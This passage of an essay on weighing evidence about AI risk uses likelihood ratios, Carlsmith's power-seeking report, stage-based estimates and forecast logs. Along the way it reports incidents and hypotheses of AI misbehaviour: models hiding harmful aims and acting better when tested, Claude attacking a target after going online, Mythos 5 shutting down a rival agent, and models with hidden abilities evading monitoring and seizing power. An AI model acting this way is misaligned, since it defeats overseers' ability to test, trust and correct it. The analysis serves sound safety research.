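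Researchers can make the same mistake with Anthropic's incidents. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of that error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter. The error explains how Claude got online, but a researcher still has to estimate how a safe model would have behaved in the same position. The incidents are weak evidence about Claude's goals if a safe model would also have attacked what it took for a simulated target, and stronger evidence if Claude noticed that the target was real and carried on.

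### Models that might be hiding something

Ruth can reasonably reply that a model concealing harmful aims would behave well in tests, because developers would retrain or withdraw it if it behaved badly. Her hypothesis predicts good behavior, so she is not inventing an excuse after the fact.

She is right about the prediction, and it is one reason safety tests are weak evidence. Suppose three-quarters of unsafe models hide their aims and always pass, while the rest pass 40% of the time. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85, which is Martin's figure. The table shows how a pass changes the probability of each possibility.

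| Kind of model | Before the test | Probability of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.95 | 52.8% |
| Unsafe and hiding it | 37.5% | 1 | 41.7% |
| Openly unsafe | 12.5% | 0.4 | 5.6% |

The probability of hidden danger rises by about 4 points, so Ruth can fairly say that the pass supports her hypothesis a little. But almost all of that gain comes from the probability of open danger, and the total probability of danger falls from 50% to 47%. Nearly all of the 41.7% probability of hidden danger was already in her estimate before the test, because she assumed that most unsafe models would hide. If she had assumed that only a quarter would hide, the same pass would have left the probability of hidden danger at about 17% and the probability of safety at 63%.

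Explaining why a hypothesis has left no visible evidence doesn't make it probable. To support the hypothesis of hidden danger, Ruth needs an observation that is more likely if the model is hiding something than if it is safe. For example, a model that is hiding something should behave better when it detects a test than when it doesn't.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how they are being tested or graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what Ruth's hypothesis suggests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat informative. These results are only modest evidence against a simple version of her hypothesis, because they concern one kind of behavior in one developer's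 models, and a model might hide more serious aims without treating ordinary warnings any differently.

Ruth could also accept that today's models are safe and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger describes most current models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about the future. These views are compatible, but by conservation of expected evidence, if bad behavior in current models would have made someone more worried about future ones, good behavior should make them less worried, even if only slightly.

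### A correct conclusion from an unreliable method

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low for the company's models as of July. Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, its monitoring, and tests for hidden misalignment, among other things. It acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

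Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

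Suppose those methods would give a verdict of "low" with probability 0.95 if the risk were low and 0.8 if it were high. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was low, and who learned only the verdict, should then raise that to about 54%. METR's own reason is instead that a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its aims. Anthropic's conclusion can therefore be correct even if its methods do not track the truth, much as Nozick's office worker was right that somebody in the office owned a Ford.

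The difference will matter more as models improve. The same methods might produce another verdict of "low" next year, when the models' capabilities may no longer be limited enough to support it. METR's reason also depends on knowing what the models can do, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

Anthropic does change its assessment in response to some evidence. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news article, reports that the company had raised its risk rating from "very low" in February, citing behavior in extreme tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival AI agent. METR is concerned about dangers that such tests would miss. METR (2026) had also disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report in March, mainly over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests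 were.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Since a company is more likely to allow a favorable review, the veto gives readers some reason to discount METR's agreement, but not its criticism, which Anthropic let through without redactions. METR had more access for its companion review of the risk that AI will automate AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

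Martin's main evidence has a similar weakness. In five years he has always been able to switch his models off. He would almost certainly have had this experience if developers will keep control until 2040. But he would also very likely have had it, say with probability 0.95, if they will later lose control to far more capable systems, because the models he has worked with may have been too limited to resist. The first probability is only about 1.05 times the second, so his five years should have moved his confidence that developers will keep control from 50% to 51%. They are good evidence for a different claim, that he could control those particular models.

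### How people read mixed evidence

Most researchers read a study and form an impression of how convincing it is, without ever writing down a likelihood ratio. That impression depends partly on whether they like the result.

The best-known demonstration is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The psychologists chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half strongly in favor of the death penalty and half strongly against it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The studies used different methods, and the psychologists varied which method went with which result.

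The students rated the quality of each study from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other one, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed.

Later research confirms that people rate the evidence in a biased way but casts doubt on the finding that their opinions move further apart. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results. They argue that the 1979 study lacked a control group and that people are poor judges of how their own opinions change. When they randomly assigned different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence to a larger sample, people on both sides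 tended to move in the direction of the evidence. They also report that no earlier replication measuring opinions before and after had found that the groups became more polarized. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) had concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent.

Biased ratings also occur in scientific disputes. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports an experiment with 662 people on whether violent video games have harmful effects. Participants who believed they do rated a study that found harmful effects 1.5 points higher than a study that found none. Skeptics rated the study that found none 0.8 points higher.

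Some extra doubt about a study that contradicts a belief may be reasonable. If a hundred careful experiments have pointed one way, a new one that points the other way is more likely to contain a mistake. But a researcher who doubts a study because of the belief can't then count the study's supposed weakness as new support for that belief.

A small bias in each rating can add up over many studies. Suppose Ruth and Martin both start at 50% and read the same ten test results, five good and five bad, which should cancel out. Ruth gives each bad result a ratio of 2 in favor of danger and each good result a ratio of only 1.1 against it, and ends up at 95%. Martin does the reverse and ends up at 5%. The experiments suggest that people seldom drift apart this quickly, but each lasted only minutes, and nobody has tested what happens when AI researchers rate evidence this way for years.

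### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible does not help much, and prompting them to consider the opposite possibility reduces bias more. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that compared these approaches, one on how people judge evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The prompt was either a direct instruction or materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind.

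A researcher can apply this to a study by asking whether they would have judged its method the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Suppose Ruth reads that a model passed a safety test, and she complains that the test had only 50 questions. She then realizes that if the model had failed the same test, she would have told all her colleagues. She should either take the pass more seriously or resolve to ignore a failure on a test that short.

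*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, explains that considering the opposite may work simply because people split the difference between two possibilities, or become less sure and choose a middle answer. That would help someone who is overconfident, but it would also pull a well-founded 95% toward 50%, and it would not help anyone tell true claims from false ones. The technique can also affect some judgments and not others. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high starting figure for a supplier put their likelihood of using that supplier again at 74%. Considering the opposite lowered this to 68% but made no clear difference to how they rated the supplier's service.

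A researcher who already knows a study's result can choose the probabilities in a likelihood ratio to protect the belief. As with preregistration, it is safer to write down both probabilities after reading the study's methods but before seeing its results. No trial has shown that doing this makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate, but it stops them from changing the numbers afterward.

Ruth and Martin have already done this for their short-term forecasts. Ruth gave the public trial of safety training a 15% chance of success if she is right, and Martin gave it 70% if he is. If they accept each other's figures, they can work out now how the result should change Ruth's 90% confidence. Success should lower it to about 66%, and failure should raise it to about 96%. If she wouldn't accept 66% after a success, she should say so before the trial begins and change her 15%.

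## Checking a long argument for weak steps and hidden error

Most strong views about AI risk, including Ruth's and Martin's, depend partly on test results and incidents and partly on a chain of reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. To check such a chain, a researcher writes out its steps, gives each one a probability, and estimates the chance that the argument as a whole is mistaken.

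### Six steps to 5%

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or hacking.

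| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
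| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically cuts the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for permanent loss of power, for example, applies only to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that skip one of the steps. A note from May 2022 raises the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the steps.

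The total is sensitive to small changes in the steps. Raising every step by 10 percentage points, with a cap at 100%, gives a total of about 13%, while lowering every step by 10 points gives 1.6%. The first total is about eight times the second, yet few people can feel the difference between being 65% and 75% sure. Carlsmith's low and high figures for the steps gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood.

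Moving every step in the same direction is a harsh test, because errors in separate judgments would partly cancel. But a gloomy or cheerful person may well err in the same direction at every step. The test also shows that more research would help most on the steps with low probabilities. Adding ten points to a 40% step multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising the last step from 95% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.05.

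### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report and published most of the results in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

People can agree on the total probability while disagreeing about the steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier steps happened. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two steps. If both learned that such systems were certain to be possible, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

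The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the step about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to permanent loss of power. If he had given both steps 40%, as Carlsmith did, his total would be 0.7%, more than 30,000 times higher. His reasons for those two numbers are therefore the best place to start checking his estimate.

In 2023, 21 superforecasters also reviewed the report. As a group, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three. Their overall estimate was 1%. This resembles the tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about whether it would cause harm. The superforecasters gave the last step only 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. But that step is largely about which futures are valuable, and a good forecasting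 record is little help in judging that.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to the format itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of catastrophe, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had at most a 2% chance of winning. By late March, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance at 75%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

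The low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. According to Arbital, Silver's mistake was giving a candidate who had already passed four stages still only an even chance at each remaining stage. When people imagine that earlier steps have happened, they usually don't change their picture of the world enough.

A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will respond badly to the dangers of AI. If they do, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, about 27%. Once five steps have happened, the response has almost certainly been bad, so the sixth has about a 90% chance.

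Two other problems can lower the final probability. People avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra step reduces the product even when the step is nearly certain. They also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's last stage.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a probability near 50% and end up with a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format. Soares's own quick guesses gave a total of 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

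Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The match is only slightly reassuring, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the numbers consistent. Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that the restatement doesn't help, because humanity then survives if any one of the six steps goes well, and a "reasonable" 50% guess for each gives a 98% chance of survival.

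Soares illustrated the opposite chain by suggesting that, to survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. Critics likewise object that Carlsmith's chain leaves out other routes to the outcome, and the objection is a good one in both cases.

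### Why a direct guess is no escape

Some outcomes require several separate things to happen, so Yudkowsky's recommendation never to reason this way goes too far. Carlsmith's example is winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If one underlying cause connects several steps, as in the example about governments and companies, the researcher can make that cause a step of its own. And one surprising nomination can't show that the method is usually biased.

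Carlsmith also points out that a direct guess can hide the same judgments. Someone who just says "30%" has still assumed something about whether people will build such systems, how hard they are to make safe, and whether anyone could stop them. Nobody else can see those assumptions, and the person guessing may not have noticed them either. If Wallace and the engineer had given only direct guesses, they would have appeared to agree.

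The researcher should use both methods and compare the results, writing down an overall probability first, then one for each step, and multiplying only after finishing all the steps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave Carlsmith's six steps probabilities that multiply to 44%, but gave 65% overall. A gap like that could mean that the step probabilities don't fully account for how the steps depend on one another, that other routes add to the risk, or that the overall figure is mostly a feeling. The researcher should find out which explanation applies before averaging the two figures.

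It also helps to write a chain for the opposite conclusion, because comparing the two can reveal errors that one chain alone would not. If someone's chain for catastrophe gives 5% and their chain for survival gives 22.5%, the two leave 72.5% unaccounted for. At least one chain must omit many routes to its outcome or include steps whose probabilities are set too low.

### How detail changes a probability

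Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely, even though each added step lowers its calculated probability. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, which cannot be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. A vivid account of how AI takes over, or of how engineers will prevent it, can have the same effect.

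Listing several routes to an outcome can also raise the total probability people give it. Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this effect in 1994 and called dividing a possibility into its parts "unpacking". When they asked students for the probability that a death was from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples can lower the total instead.

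Listing routes to an AI catastrophe can reveal ones that an estimate leaves out. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, leaves out people using AI to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish systems that pursue the wrong goals from harmful human use, failures within organizations and competition that rewards unsafe deployment. They also describe a gradual loss of human influence that need not begin with a disaster. They insist that each step in each route needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause a financial collapse, for instance, does not show that humanity couldn't recover from one.

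Sienicki and Sienicki decline to multiply factors such as capability and autonomy together in one general formula, because different factors matter on different routes to catastrophe. People can, for example, do great harm by misusing a system with little autonomy. Their approach avoids false precision, but it doesn't tell a reader how worried to be. A researcher who wants a number has to estimate each route separately and avoid counting any catastrophe twice.

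Splitting a risk into separate routes can distort the total. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10%, but gives 4% to each of five routes that cannot occur together, for a total of 20%. They may have remembered real dangers while making the list, or the list may only have drawn their attention to catastrophe. To check, they should list the ways of avoiding catastrophe in equal detail. If those add up to 110%, the two lists total 130%, and dividing 20% by 130% gives a risk of about 15%. This correction is crude because it assumes that listing inflated both sides equally, but it keeps one side from seeming more likely just because its list is longer. A dismissive researcher who can name ten safeguards and only one danger needs the same correction.

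### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful set of steps gives a probability only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a million and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total risk of about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that risk comes from the possible flaw, even though the argument is 99.9% likely to be sound.

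An argument can have flaws in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. American scientists expected a 1954 nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

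Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about future AI probably fail more often, because they are harder to check by experiment and have fewer established theories to build on.

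Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an unnoticed error. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of producing matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was lower, below 1 in a trillion per year.

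According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist gave an even more extreme figure for a later collider, saying in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even a 1 in a billion chance of an error in the reasoning would matter far more than that figure.

### Confident doom and confident safety

Few people claim to know the risk from AI to within one in a million, but the formula also matters at ordinary levels of confidence. For the table, suppose one argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, another implies a 99.9% chance, and each argument has a 20% chance of being flawed.

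| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total after the argument for safety | Total after the argument for doom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 80.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Neither person can keep their original confidence. The person who believes in safety must raise their estimate of the risk by a factor of 3 to 100. The person who believes in doom must raise their estimate of the chance of survival from 0.1% to between 10% and 20%, a factor of at least 100. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry, although they concentrate on claims of safety.

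Allowing for a possible flaw usually changes a moderate estimate less than an extreme one. If an argument implies a 10% risk, and the risk would also be about 10% if the argument were flawed, the estimate stays the same. But if Carlsmith's argument had a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were 20%, the estimate would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Carlsmith suspected that specific visions of the future like this one are generally wrong, and added that friends and colleagues were heavily selected for concern about AI. Because Carlsmith tried to allow for both doubts within the probabilities for the steps, readers can't tell how much either doubt changed the estimate. This is a reason to estimate the chance of error separately.

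Arguments that dismiss AI risk should be checked in the same way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one that starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty. If that is so, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the risk. We already have other reasons to reduce them, so we have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper describes the last of the argument's four premises, which links these points to the conclusion about resources, as open to debate. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the others, there is a 34% chance that at least one is false. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, a person would have to think it 97% likely even if the argument failed, so most of their confidence must come from something other than the argument.

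### The risk if the argument is flawed

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed, because it cannot come from the argument itself. For the later collider, Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what the number should be, and they could only calculate how low it would have to be. If the collider were acceptable at up to 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

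Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. Researchers disagree about whether the same answer applies to AI. A dismissive researcher thinks that without a specific argument for danger, AI is just another technology and the risk is tiny, while an alarmed one thinks that creating systems more capable than humans is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise. They can agree about every flaw in an argument and still give very different estimates of the overall risk, because they assume different levels of risk if the argument fails.

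*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned about the launch. In such cases, the probabilities have to come from experts' judgments, and people will dispute them. The paper argues that we have to work with these disputed probabilities because waiting is also a choice. That is a reason to make an estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

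A researcher can make the number less arbitrary by first naming the most likely flaw. It should be specific, such as "safety training works better than the argument assumes", because "the argument is wrong somewhere" gives them nothing to estimate. They then ask what other evidence and other routes to the same outcome would imply if the argument had that flaw. If better safety training defeats an argument for doom, the remaining risk from uncontrolled AI may be small, but people could still misuse AI. If the flaw is only an arithmetic mistake, the corrected figure could be higher or lower. It also helps to ask a critic of the argument for their number and work out the total with each.

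A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it would still hold when the first is wrong. In the safety case for the later collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be electrically charged, and that old stars showed that even stable, uncharged ones could not consume the Earth quickly. A developer might similarly argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that its monitoring would catch an attempt. If each argument has a 20% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail only 4% of the time. But a model with hidden abilities might be able both to cause a catastrophe and to evade the monitoring. If one mistake would defeat both arguments, the chance that both fail is still close to 20%.

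## Keeping and scoring a record of forecasts

A forecast log is a dated list of claims about the near future, each with a probability, which its owner marks true or false once the outcome is known. Most of the checks so far deal with the reasons for a belief, but a log shows how often the person who holds the belief is right. Ruth and Martin already have three shared forecasts due at the end of 2027, but three outcomes are too few to judge anyone by, so each starts a log.

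### What to write down, and when

In one week of January, Martin enters four forecasts.

| Claim | Forecast | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday's training run will at least halve the model's rate of forbidden actions | 70% | His team's test results |
| The best score on a named coding benchmark on June 30 | 90% sure of 78% to 91% | The benchmark's public leaderboard |
| A named competitor will release a new model by March 31 | 80% | The company's website |
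| A named AI bill will pass its committee by April 30 | 10% | The legislature's records |

More than half of the forecasts in the researcher's log are about his own experiments. The results arrive within days, and they depend less on how fast the whole industry moves than the other outcomes he forecasts. Benchmark scores and company and policy events bear more directly on his views about AI risk, but he may have to wait months for them. He aims to make three forecasts a week, or about 150 a year.

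Martin also needs a rule for choosing questions, because people tend to pick ones they feel sure about. He forecasts the result of every experiment his team runs, before it starts, and takes the rest of his questions from other people's lists. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Nicholas Carlini, 2024) has about 30 questions, half asking for a probability and half for a range that the reader is 90% sure contains the answer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a yearly survey on benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion.

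Ruth and Martin settle each other's claims, and neither sees the other's probability before ruling. They also need rules for sources that change, a problem that affected two of the 11 questions in the 2025 edition of the survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, OpenAI stopped rating one of the risks in the survey, so nobody could settle that question. The final score on another question rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written its analysis. Ruth and Martin decide to cancel a claim if its source disappears, and otherwise to use the figure the source gives 30 days after the deadline.

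When Martin changes his mind, he adds a new dated entry without changing the old one. The date matters because later forecasters know more. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score on one math benchmark from about 2% to 24%. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 forecasters overall, but eighth among the 138 who had answered before the announcement.

Once a month, Ruth and Martin check whether the claims whose deadlines have passed came true. They wait for at least 50 outcomes before drawing conclusions, since a bad month could easily be bad luck.

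### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose that 15 of the 20 claims that Martin put at 90% come true. A calibrated person would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so the result is fair evidence of overconfidence. But 20 forecasts are often too few to reveal a real problem. If Martin's 90% claims come true only 75% of the time in the long run, he will still get at least 16 right in about 41% of sets of 20, and may then decide that nothing is wrong.

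| Claims given 90% | Result that counts as a warning | Chance of a warning if 90% come true in the long run | If 80% do | If 75% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer right | 4% | 37% | 59% |
| 50 | 40 or fewer right | 2% | 56% | 84% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer right | 4% | 87% | 99% |

A researcher who scores 20 forecasts is more likely than not to miss a calibration error of ten percentage points, which would matter in most decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) likewise notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments.

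Martin can learn more from a small log by pooling his forecasts instead of checking only those at 90%. He first reverses every claim he put below 50%, so that a 10% chance of a bill passing becomes a 90% chance of it not passing. If he is calibrated, the expected number of true claims is the sum of his probabilities, and the variance is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the probability he gave each claim. With 30 claims at 90% and 30 at 70%, he should expect 27 + 21 = 48 to come true. The variance is 30 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.21 = 9, so the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically varies by chance, is 3. If fewer than 42 come true, the total is more than two standard deviations below the expected 48, and he should suspect overconfidence.

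All of these figures are valid only if the claims turn out true or false independently. Forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because many of them depend on the pace of progress. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the formula used earlier for colleagues who share their mistakes implies that 20 forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones, and 100 forecasts hardly more. Martin's standard deviation would rise from 3 to about 13, and even 40 true claims out of 60 would be unremarkable. Nobody knows the real correlation, though Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together.

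A shared cause can make a forecasting record misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that nine years in ten are ordinary, and each of Ruth's 90% claims then has a 95% chance of coming true. In the tenth year, progress takes an unexpected turn, and each claim has only a 45% chance. Over many years, 90% of her claims come true, so she is perfectly calibrated. Yet the chance that she gets 15 or fewer of 20 right in a given year is about 10%, compared with 4% if the claims were independent. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the unusual years, when she gets about nine right. An overconfident colleague could have a nearly perfect record over several ordinary years.

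Ruth can spread her forecasts over several years and include more results from separate experiments. Adding more benchmark questions for the same year would barely help. She can also balance claims that some scores will be at least a given figure with claims that others will be at most a given figure, so that a year of fast progress would make some of her claims come true and others fail.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

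People can sometimes detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes a question that asked readers what share of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers gave a range they were 90% sure of. They could have answered 0% to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

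This shows that the group was overconfident, but not which members were. Suppose five readers say 60% to 75% and five say 80% to 95%. If the answer is 90%, the second five are right and may have had good reasons for their narrow ranges. Even someone who misses may be well calibrated, because a calibrated person's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. But if everyone in a group is calibrated, about 90% of the group's ranges must contain the answer on average over many questions. A single question on which half must miss could be an exception, but Carlini found overconfidence on all the questions, which is much harder to explain that way.

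Still, given this result, a reader with no reason to think they know more than the other respondents should put the chance that their own 90% range is right on that question at no more than 50%.

Ruth can try this by collecting 90% ranges for the same quantity from ten colleagues and finding the value that lies inside the most ranges. If no value lies inside more than six, at least four ranges will miss the true value, whereas ten calibrated people would average one miss. She repeats this for several quantities before drawing a conclusion. The check detects overconfidence only when it makes people disagree. If all ten colleagues give the same narrow range, they pass even if the range is wrong.

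A person working alone can use the retest on ranges described earlier. If the two ranges don't overlap and no news explains the change, at least one of them must be wrong.

Carlini's questions concern 2027 and 2030, so most of the results are still to come. In February 2025, Carlini thought OpenAI's o3 model would probably beat over 90% of contestants, which would make the lower ranges wrong. Another question was how many mathematical theorems AI would solve. By August 2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A reader whose range ended below a dozen may already be wrong, depending on which theorems count.

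### What two real records look like

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that August review, also answered the 2025 survey in December 2024 and scored those answers a year later on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Cotra forecast that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Roughly half of that error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. With the same growth rate and a more accurate start of $6.4 billion, the forecast would have been about $24 billion.

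Cotra still came third among more than 400 forecasters, because the others had also missed the growth in revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion. A good rank shows that someone did better than the other forecasters, who may not have been very accurate.

In 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated AI's usefulness. Cotra would have expected the opposite errors, which people often say forecasters make, and had the impression of having made them in earlier years, but had written down no clear predictions to check. By March 2026, Cotra's new forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low, and by August AI was reaching ten listed milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. If Cotra had lowered every forecast of AI's abilities after 2025, the 2026 forecasts would have been worse. A forecaster's errors in one year may reflect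 the pace of AI progress that year more than a lasting tendency.

In 2022, Eli Lifland reviewed more than two years of forecasting. Lifland's yes-or-no forecasts were well calibrated and perhaps slightly underconfident, but the numerical forecasts were overprecise because outcomes fell too often at the far edges of the stated ranges. A single figure for overconfidence would have hidden this difference, so Ruth and Martin should score probabilities and ranges separately.

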